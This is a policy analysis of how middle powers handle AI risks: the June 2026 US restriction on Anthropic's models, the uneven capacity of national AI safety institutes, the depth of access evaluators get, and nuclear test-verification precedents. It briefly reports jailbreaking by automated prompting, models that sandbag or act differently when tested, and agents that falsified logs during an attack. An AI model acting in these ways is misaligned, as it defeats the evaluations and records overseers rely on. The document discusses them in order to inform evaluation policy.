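Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also said that AI must always remain under human control, but he gave more practical reasons for signing. According to The Straits Times, he wrote on 22 September that Singapore wanted to use AI to benefit its people and had to guard against the risks. He added that effective safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks cross borders. A country with that outlook has good reason to support testing and less reason to support a halt, which would also interrupt the benefits.

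### Misuse by attackers

Misuse is when a person causes harm with an AI that does what they want. Developers could promise to test whether a model helps people make pathogens or break into networks, and to withhold dangerous abilities from the public. But a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief, so governments that fear cyberattacks often want tight restrictions with an exemption for themselves.

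The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, which the two prime ministers issued after their officials' first AI dialogue in April 2026, covers the testing and controlled release of models with advanced cyber abilities. It says these arrangements should be "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". It doesn't define a responsible partner, but both governments presumably count themselves as one.

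### Military use

The military fear concerns governments more than companies. Governments would answer it by committing to a rule, binding on their armed forces, that a person must make certain decisions. Brazil has pressed for such a rule on autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks.

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents committed to human control of nuclear decisions, but European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that they did not define how this would work in practice. It proposes that decision-makers should at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The last condition would be hard for an outsider to check, since the time available depends on the crisis.

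The September call might have lost some supporters if it had included military AI, since several had abstained in UN votes on autonomous weapons. Including it would also have put companies in a difficult position. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A developer that promised foreign governments the same limits could expect similar treatment at home.

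### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A country with excellent access to AI can still fear that someone will take it away. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared computing power to the emergency stocks her country keeps. She argued that a state should know where anything essential comes from, who controls it and what happens if the supply stops. She added that this had nothing to do with racing to build frontier AI.

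The supplier's government would make a matching commitment to publish its grounds for cutting off access, give notice before doing so, and exempt hospitals, power grids and other essential services. None of the three texts of autumn 2026 contains anything like this, even though Washington had shown its allies the danger in practice that June.

### The access restriction of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, the American government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

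The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way, found by Amazon researchers, to get round Fable's safeguards, according to a Reuters account in Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. The company argued that the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. Foreign customers had no way to judge the company's account of its dispute with its own government.

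The public lost Fable, but losing Mythos mattered more to governments because about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using it to look for weaknesses in energy, water, health and telecoms systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries affected.

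The order came three days before the G7 summit opened in Évian, France, so the leaders of several of these countries could complain to President Trump in person. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the leaders and technology executives that European use of the best American models was in both sides' interest. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for close coordination with Washington because the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

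Delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to the restricted models. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, President Macron argued that this access would also serve American interests, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme.

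On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. In return, Anthropic added a safeguard against the method that had prompted the order. It also agreed to give the government early access to future models for testing and to report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

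Washington therefore got reports of misuse and a look at new models before release from the episode, which was much of what the September signatories would later seek. As far as the press reported, foreign users regained access but got no assurance that they would keep it.

The order strengthened an existing fear of relying on American AI. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate*, notes that foreign governments were worried about this before June, and that the European Union and Canada were already prepared to spend billions on alternatives. After the order, allies discussed the fear more openly. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the shutdown a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty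 debate across Europe*.

It is harder to show that the episode pushed governments towards the September call. Of the seven affected countries that Clubic names, only Germany and Australia were on the first list of signatories. The other five countries' absence from that list makes sense, because the call offered them little protection against another shutdown.

On its face, the order also did roughly what people who fear misuse want a government to do, which is to restrict a powerful model because its safeguards might fail. Allies objected because Washington singled out foreigners, explained little and consulted nobody. Anthropic itself said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A middle power that asks the United States to control its models more strictly would be wise to ask for such a process too, or it may get another order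 like the one in June.

How much the fear of losing access matters in future depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives. If a free model can do nearly the same work, losing access is only an inconvenience.

### Exclusion from the benefits

Countries that already have the best models worry about dependence, whereas those that may never get or afford them worry about exclusion. Promises of money, computing power, training or cheap access would help the second group. India has made this its main theme. The declaration from its February summit was built around "AI for All", and Modi and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, repeated the slogan in their joint statement. They promised to help other countries with training and technical assistance, while respecting national laws and priorities. Respect for national laws and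 priorities also protects India from outside rules on how it uses AI.

Brazil connects exclusion with the power of foreign companies. At the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, President Lula said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool for millionaires to manipulate people. A government with this view may see safety tests run by American firms and their allies as part of the concentration of power it objects to. This could help explain why no Latin American country was on the first September list, though the sponsors' haste is at least as likely an explanation.

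The United Arab Emirates has the money to avoid exclusion and wants to be seen as a provider. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, it announced a $1 billion initiative to expand AI in Africa. But its data centres need American chips, which it can't get without Washington's permission, so dependence is a more immediate problem than exclusion. It gave up little by signing the September call, because the text restricts neither chip imports nor the use of AI by governments.

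South Korea has a strong domestic industry and shares several of these positions. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up dangerous or friendly, and warned that a wide technology gap would entrench inequality between countries. South Korea later lost access to Mythos along with the others, but it did not join the September call at its launch. Mandatory testing could burden South Korean companies that hope to catch up with the frontier, but it would mostly benefit those that use American models.

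### Similar fears, different remedies

Governments can also share a fear and disagree about what to do. Britain is the clearest case. Andy Burnham's warning in November about AI that improves itself was as stark as anything the September signatories wrote, yet his government never signed their call and seems to have given no public reason. One plausible explanation is that Burnham wanted to keep Washington willing to negotiate in the G20. Another is that Britain already had some of what the call requested, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch. The sponsors did not treat Britain as an opponent, and Støre asked that same week for a bigger role for the coming British presidency of the G20.

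Burnham also presents AI's benefits alongside its risks. His government's account of the Paris meeting on 9 November mentioned AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia, according to Libnanews. That may reassure an American administration that suspects foreign safety proposals are meant to hold back its companies.

At the same meeting, Takaichi called on countries to share more information on assessing risks and offered the expertise of Japan's AI institute. She holds that states may monitor models in different ways, so Japan can support common tests without accepting common rules on how to respond to a bad result. A promise to publish results would suit Japan, but a duty to stop at a shared threshold probably would not.

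Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, considers the EU's AI Act sufficient. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. For a European official, meeting the first demand of the September call therefore largely means enforcing existing law. But the reports go to Brussels, and the Act does not entitle Kenya or Singapore to see them. Von der Leyen's decision to sign the call is compatible with Virkkunen's view as long as the call is mainly for the benefit of countries outside the Union.

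### Trading control for access

Members with different priorities can agree by combining their demands, which negotiators call linkage. Suppose state A values outside control of AI developers at 8 and guaranteed access to their models at 2, while state B values control at 2 and access at 8. Each state puts the burden of joining the coalition, in diplomatic effort and American displeasure, at 4.

| Demand | State A's net gain | State B's net gain |
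|---|---|---|
| Control alone | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Access alone | 2 − 4 = −2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Both | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

B rejects a demand for control alone and A rejects a demand for access alone, but both accept a demand for both. Each supports something it cares little about in return for support on something it cares about a great deal.

A and B can agree on a package that combines their demands, but a frontier state has to deliver it. Suppose that state gains 7 from an agreement with both members, but loses 5 by accepting control and another 4 by guaranteeing access. It would grant either demand alone, but the member whose demand was not met would then drop out. It refuses the full package because it would lose 9 and gain only 7, so no version of the agreement satisfies all three states.

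Macron in effect argued at Évian that guaranteeing access would burden the United States less than Washington thinks, because American companies will sell more AI if supply is reliable. If he is right and the burden of guaranteeing access is 1, the total burden of the package is 6 and it goes through. Linkage works best when the added demand is easy for the state that has to meet it.

The frontier state could also try to split the coalition. If Washington made B a trusted partner and gave it access separately, B would gain only the 2 points of control from joining A and would give up 4, so it would leave. A trusted-partner scheme could therefore reassure worried allies and weaken their demand for testing, whether or not Washington intended to weaken it.

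Adding up the values also assumes that control and access don't interfere with each other, but they may. If wider access gives more parties a dangerous model, A might count the access as a loss, and the package would need rules on who receives the model and how they secure it.

### The wording on benefits

In the September text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Some readers will think this phrase holds the group together, because it lets Kenya and South Africa sign a text about risk without appearing to endorse rich countries keeping the best technology for themselves.

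On a less generous reading, the phrase makes the demand unclear. Nearly any safeguard delays or restricts somebody's access, so a company that dislikes a test could claim it widens the gap. The sentence does not specify which of the two aims takes priority when they conflict.

This second problem is smaller than it looks, because the wording on benefits is in the call's introduction and none of the three numbered demands includes access to models. The call asks governments to spread expertise and evaluation, which would help a country judge AI more than obtain it. The problem does not affect the demand for independent testing.

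For the same reason, the phrase offers state B less than it wants. In the example, if control is certain and access has probability *p*, B joins when 2 + 8*p* is more than 4, so it needs to believe the chance of real access is better than one in four. A vague sentence might sustain that belief for a few months, but B would probably lose it during a negotiation in which nobody offers money or models.

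The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), a text from outside government, lists benefit-sharing alongside restraint as a way to reduce the risks of an AI arms race. On that view, countries that expect a share of the benefits have less reason to race. The September signatories could have made the same argument but did not spell it out. The phrase probably helped more than it hurt, because it made signing easier and left the testing demand intact. The difficulty will come later, when someone has to specify which benefits will be shared and who will pay for them.

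### Whether the fears are converging

There is little good evidence that governments are coming to fear the same things. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. One round of polling cannot show a trend, and the question did not separate worry about rogue AI from worry about losing a job. People may also fear things that their governments consider minor.

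Votes at the United Nations are a little more informative. Steady majorities for resolutions on autonomous weapons suggest that concern about these weapons is widespread and fairly stable, although the United States now opposes the resolutions. The divided vote on civilian AI in November 2026 is weaker evidence, because it was partly about who had written the text. Governments have not yet voted on testing frontier models or on guaranteed access to them.

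Leaders' statements suggest some movement. After June, European governments, Japan and India all spoke about access in similar terms, and after the summer's incidents more leaders talked about human control. But leaders can mention a new fear in a speech without giving anything up. Governments would reveal more about their priorities if Washington revived the trusted-partners idea and offered some of the September signatories access on condition that they stop asking for outside checks.

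## Gaps in expertise, computing power and access

To negotiate about any AI danger, a government needs evidence about what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether a developer's account of an accident is complete. A capacity gap is a difference between states in the expertise, computing power, money or access needed to get that evidence. One gap separates all the middle powers from the frontier states, whose companies build the models and whose governments can give those companies orders. Another exists among the middle powers, since some have testing institutes with dozens of specialists and others have no specialists.

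Middle powers can close the gap in expertise among themselves more easily than they can gain authority over foreign laboratories. Moldova could hire a few specialists or borrow them from a neighbour, but hiring would not give Canada authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

### How the institutes compare

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-equipped testing body of any middle power. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams, and funding of £66 million a year. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

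For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter saw a chatbot refuse to explain how to make anthrax, then give a step-by-step recipe after specialists at a British institute used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A ministry official with an ordinary account would probably have seen only the refusals.

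The table compares Britain's institute with five others and with one signatory of the September call that seems to have no institute. The figures outside Britain date from 2024 and 2025, so some have probably grown.

| Body | Staff | Public money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Priority use of public facilities worth over £1.5 billion |
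| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Small core team; two partner bodies run much of the research | C$50 million over five years | C$2 billion national programme, mainly for researchers and companies |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30, with a target of 200 | Part of a larger agency's budget | National research machines |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned | Part of a state research institute's budget | National research machines |
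| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of a university research centre | S$50 million for the whole centre | National research machines |
| EU AI Office | Over 125, only some of them working on model safety | About €47 million at its launch | The Union's shared supercomputers |
| Moldova | No known testing body | None known | None known |

Canada spends less than a tenth as much on its institute each year as Britain does. Japan's staffing target would bring its institute close to the size of Britain's, if it can find enough people. Pay makes hiring difficult everywhere. The British institute offers most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

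National supercomputers help an institute only if it can book enough time on them. Too little time affects its findings as well as its speed. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent with more computing power can try more ways of breaking into a network. An institute on a small budget will therefore tend to find models safer than they are.

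Official budgets explain little of the gap with the United States. The American government's testing centre was to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British figure. The United States has an advantage because the developers are under its jurisdiction and its intelligence agencies have their own experts. The companies also have far more money than any institute. Five American companies' planned capital spending for 2026 would equal the British institute's annual budget in just over an hour. That comparison exaggerates the institute's handicap, since testing a model is much cheaper than building data centres, but it explains why governments can't outbid the companies for staff.

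### What each level of access shows

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface. Such a test can show that the model is able to produce working instructions for a pathogen, but a refusal or failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because safeguards may be masking an ability that a better prompt would bring out.

Companies also limit how many questions a user can ask, which may leave too few results for a reliable estimate (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). If a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 independent attempts has a 90% chance of missing it. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Because the public interface opens only on release, the evaluator's findings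 also come too late to delay the launch.

Some developers give evaluators early access to a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only" because it does not refuse requests. This lets evaluators better estimate how much harm the model could assist. They can then repeat the tests with the safeguards on to measure how much harm those safeguards prevent. If the developer also shares the reasoning the model writes before answering, evaluators can more easily tell a real inability from a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Still, a different way of questioning the model might reveal stronger abilities. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility the British institute is studying.

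A developer's internal records can show what questioning its model would not, such as whether the developer did the tests it claimed, left out a bad result or overlooked an accident. These records include training data, the results of the developer's own tests and logs of how its staff used the model. Unless evaluators can search the company's systems themselves, they depend on what the company hands over. Even complete logs may mislead, because AI agents can falsify them, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their logs in the attack on Hugging Face.

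The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Evaluators with this access can watch the model's internal activity as it answers. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate assessments. Evaluators still can't use it to prove a model safe, because researchers can't yet determine from the weights everything a model might do. Inspectors also can't learn from one model's weights what its successor will be like or who else is running a copy.

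Evaluators also need time at every level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More generous arrangements give evaluators over twenty working days, enough to design new tests and repeat doubtful ones.

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list the risks of outside access, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Their study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not government regulators, though the same concerns apply to a foreign ministry. If thirty governments were given the weights, spies would have thirty more places to steal them from. Technical controls can reduce this risk,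 for example by letting evaluators examine a model's internal activity through a restricted connection without receiving a copy.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it stands to gain from wider access, but the British case supports its point. The New York Times reports that the British institute's researchers do not receive information on how the leading models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies brief the institute on their methods but withhold the data and records.

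### Access by permission

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days later. But it had no legal right to the model, and by September its position looked much weaker.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

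Later that month, the American government was the obstacle. On 24 September, Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico story that Washington wanted to review new models before British testers saw them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

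A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were American companies. If so, American officials must have finished with Mythos and GPT-6 Astra before the British institute received them. Alternatively, the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

Britain recovered at least part of its access. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but acknowledged that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

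Narayan did not name all the models. He had told parliament in January that the government does not regularly comment on which ones the institute tests, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but it means other countries relying on Britain can't always tell whether it has examined a particular model.

An evaluator in a middle power normally needs the developer's agreement, and the developer's government must at least tolerate the evaluation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that an executive order has strengthened the US government's claim to see a model before anyone else.

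The European Union is the main exception, because it can legally demand access. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to require access to a general-purpose model on the European market, including its source code, to evaluate it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer could respond by keeping its best model out of Europe, and if the United States ordered it not to share that model, it could not comply with both American and European law.

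Even good access to new releases doesn't cover the models that companies use only internally. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, the British institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia's summary. The institute was also warning about how quickly AI was automating the companies' research, but it had to rely on the companies for much of its evidence, and many of the letter's figures came from their own estimates.

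### Negotiating without evidence

A state that cannot assess evidence can ask for "enough" access for evaluators, as the September call did, but it will find it harder to specify how much is enough. A specialist might ask for a version of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, unlimited questions and twenty working days of access. The developer could then accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, and everyone would later know whether it had done what it agreed to do.

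Without that knowledge, a negotiator can ask for too little and accept as a concession something the company was already doing. A negotiator can also ask for too much. For example, a government that demands copies of the weights when a restricted connection would be enough gives the developer a credible security reason to refuse.

States can borrow some of the expertise they lack. For example, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that negotiators could write into an agreement. The lowest, for minor updates, involves questioning the model with little background information. The middle level, for a model with a significant jump in ability, adds a partial view of its internal workings and substantial information. The highest, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results, gives full access to the model and comprehensive information. Vague wording is a problem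 even for well-equipped drafters. The European Union's code of practice for developers requires only "appropriate" access, although its drafters had far more specialist help than most governments can afford.

The ability to judge test results is harder to borrow. A state without evaluators must trust the developer or a better-equipped partner, and the partner adds more if it can run its own tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and the developer's tests miss half of the dangerous ones but raise no false alarms. The developer clears 950 models, of which 50 (5.3%) are dangerous. If a British team then runs independent tests on those 950 and also misses half of the dangerous ones, it clears 925 models, of which 25 (2.7%) are dangerous. But if the team has only the access and test results that the developer chose to share, it might miss the same 50, and the risk would still be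 5.3% even though two organisations had approved the models.

The partner also has its own interests. Britain wants the United States to agree to a compact at the G20 and needs American consent to test American models, so it has reasons to avoid embarrassing either Washington or the companies. There is no good evidence that Britain has softened a finding, and the institute has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so Kenya or Norway would have to take the unpublished part on trust.

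Differences in expertise among members also affect who writes the coalition's demands. Governments with specialists will usually write the first technical draft, and the others may sign it without knowing what it would require of them. They may learn only later that the agreed tests need computing power they do not have, or leave out languages their citizens speak.

### Networks and borrowed institutes

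Governments have tried to reduce these gaps by pooling their work. In San Francisco in November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission launched an international network of AI safety institutes. By February 2026 the network was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

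The network's first joint exercise, by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested a version of Meta's Llama, a model anyone could download. The teams found that small differences in how they set up a test could change its results, a useful finding for countries that want to accept one another's evaluations. Because the model was already public, the exercise did not address access to unreleased models, and membership of the network gives no right to that access.

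Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source testing platform, according to CEPA, a think tank. The institute said it agreed in May 2026 to collaborate with its Australian counterpart on evaluation methods and share research findings. A small country with a few engineers and money for computing could use Inspect to repeat a published test on any model it can access.

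South-East Asia is further behind. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, but left ministers to work out its operating rules and funding. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, but it is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Nine months after the declaration, Kao (2026) said in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* that the network would be formally established within the year.

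Differences among ASEAN's members could make such a network useful but hard to run. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* cites an index of governments' readiness for AI in which Singapore leads the region and Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos score far lower. The index suggests where the specialists are, though it is a poor measure of the ability to test models because it mostly covers whether governments can use AI. For now, the network would mainly spread Singapore's knowledge to its neighbours. Like them, Singapore has no right of access to American companies' unreleased models.

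Norway's agreement with Britain is more practical but just as cautious. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November 2026 says the two governments will explore sharing good practice on testing between the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, with help from their cyber security agencies. It also mentions exchanging knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no rights or obligations and does not promise Norway access to any model. Norwegian officials could learn a good deal about how to test, and perhaps something about what the British have found.

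On 30 November, Andy Burnham went further and offered to open the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain can share training, software and advice without anyone's permission. It could also take specialists from Kenya or Singapore into the institute for a year. But developers give the institute access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Britain, so visiting specialists might be unable to join the most important tests unless the developer agreed. Washington could also object, as the American order of June showed.

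Burnham's offer would help most with the gap among middle powers. It would do more to narrow the gap with the frontier states if Britain could persuade developers to let it share confidential results, and how it reached them, with named partners. Other governments could then question Britain's conclusions without having the model themselves.

### Sweden and the seismic experts

States without nuclear weapons had a similar problem during the Cold War. They wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing, but lacked the weapons laboratories and spy satellites that the superpowers used to watch each other. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

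Sweden, which gave up its own nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, had good seismologists and a station at Hagfors that could pick up distant explosions. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. Swedish scientists chaired the group throughout its twenty years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman. Experts from both alliances and from neutral countries took part.

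Seismology suited this sort of cooperation. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that stations on other continents can record. Because the waves take longer to reach more distant stations, analysts can use arrival times from at least four stations to calculate the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. They can also use the waves to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake rock slips along a fault, so an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the interior are equally strong. No single country had enough well-placed stations to monitor the whole world reliably, so even small states could contribute.

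The group tested its designs with real data. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements from 75 stations over two months. In 1991, 34 countries exchanged full recordings from about 60 stations, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A third trial began in 1995 and ran almost like a permanent service. The trials revealed poor coverage of the southern hemisphere and a lot of slow manual work, problems the scientists could fix before anyone relied on the system.

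Experts had spent twenty years working on ways to detect nuclear tests by the time governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, so much of its monitoring network was familiar technology. The network later detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, though a state could try to muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The experts worked by consensus and had no mandate to decide how much certainty a treaty needed. Their work did not produce the political decision to ban tests, and the treaty has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

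The joint tests by AI institutes resemble the early seismic trials because in both, scientists learned how differences in method affect results before governments had agreed on any rule. The seismic group also shows that a middle power can lead such work for decades if it keeps paying for the specialists.

### The Six-Nation offer

In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania began the Six-Nation Initiative, which urged the nuclear powers to stop testing and building weapons. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States refused, arguing in part that nobody could adequately verify a ban.

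In August 1986, the six met in Ixtapa, Mexico, and offered to help with verification. They proposed sending experts to the American and Soviet test sites and stationing observers at some 20 to 30 existing seismic stations in each country. They would also inspect large chemical explosions, which could be mistaken for nuclear tests or help to hide them. The arrangement would initially run for a year while the superpowers negotiated a permanent one.

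Mikhail Gorbachev accepted, on the condition that the United States did too. President Reagan declined, because the United States wanted to keep testing as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for deterrence. His government preferred to talk directly with Moscow about better ways to measure the size of explosions. The six never sent their observers, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

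The offer still made one American argument harder to use. After a credible proposal to monitor both countries, Washington had to rely more openly on its wish to keep testing. A group of middle powers with good evaluators could make a similar offer to developers or to the American government. If their stated objection to outside checks is that foreigners lack the skill or can't keep secrets, a serious offer would show whether that is the real reason, though it would not oblige them to agree.

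Private scientists got further than the six governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists were setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Moscow had a political interest in showing that its moratorium was genuine, but the instruments still produced useful data from a country that had long refused foreign monitoring.

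### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

If inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons watched a warhead being dismantled, they could learn how to build one, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to prevent. But if the owner hid the warhead's design completely, the inspectors couldn't tell whether the warhead was real. Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007.

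In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock warhead from storage through dismantling, using seals, tags, cameras and radiation measurements to check that nobody replaced or removed parts. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host could let inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they must not see.

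The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a device that takes a detailed radiation reading from a closed container, compares it with criteria that both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or a red light. The inspectors never see the reading, which could reveal secrets of the design. The host needs to be sure that the device will not leak information, and the inspectors need to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices together and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart.

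The exercises indicated that a state without nuclear weapons could help to verify dismantlement without learning how to make a bomb. But the governments taking part were friendly, and the warhead was a dummy. The method could confirm that the object in the container was the same one throughout, but it could not fully establish that the object had been a real warhead. Sweden and the United States later joined the two countries in further work, including a larger exercise in Britain in 2017.

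An AI evaluator could in principle use a similar arrangement, in which an agreed test runs on the developer's machines and the evaluator sees only the result. Some of the necessary tools exist, but Charnock and colleagues note that they need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium's radiation, a physical property that both sides could agree to measure. They would have to agree on which test shows that a model is dangerous, then update it as models change.

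### Where the comparison breaks down

Sweden could record Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission because the seismic waves reached its station at Hagfors. Swedish scientists could therefore build up decades of independent evidence before either superpower agreed to anything. Software produces no such signal. If a model in a California laboratory learns to attack computer networks, no instrument in Oslo can detect that it has done so or that someone has copied it.

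The consent of the developer and its government therefore matters much more than consent did in seismology. The warhead exercises are closer to the AI case because the inspectors also could learn nothing until the host let them in. These exercises are also the least tested of the three precedents, since no nuclear-armed state has yet used their methods to let a country without nuclear weapons verify the dismantling of a real warhead.

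Middle powers get some evidence without needing anyone's permission, both from models whose developers publish the weights and from attacks on their own systems, such as Australia's health data portal. A coalition that collected this evidence in a common format could compare the same agent's behaviour in several countries and more easily notice when a developer's account left something out.

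## What a coalition can offer or withhold

A coalition can try to win the consent that foreign evaluators need by offering something or threatening to withhold it. Its members control several things that the American and Chinese AI industries use, including chip-making machines, electricity and access to hundreds of millions of customers, but this control gives them power only under certain conditions. The European Union's AI Act, the most developed attempt to use such power for outside checks on AI, is only a few months into enforcement.

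### The leverage argument

The case that middle powers have leverage rests on four premises:

- The frontier states or their companies need something that coalition members control.
- The members can withhold it together.
- Losing it would cost the target more than complying.
- The target believes that the members would go through with it.

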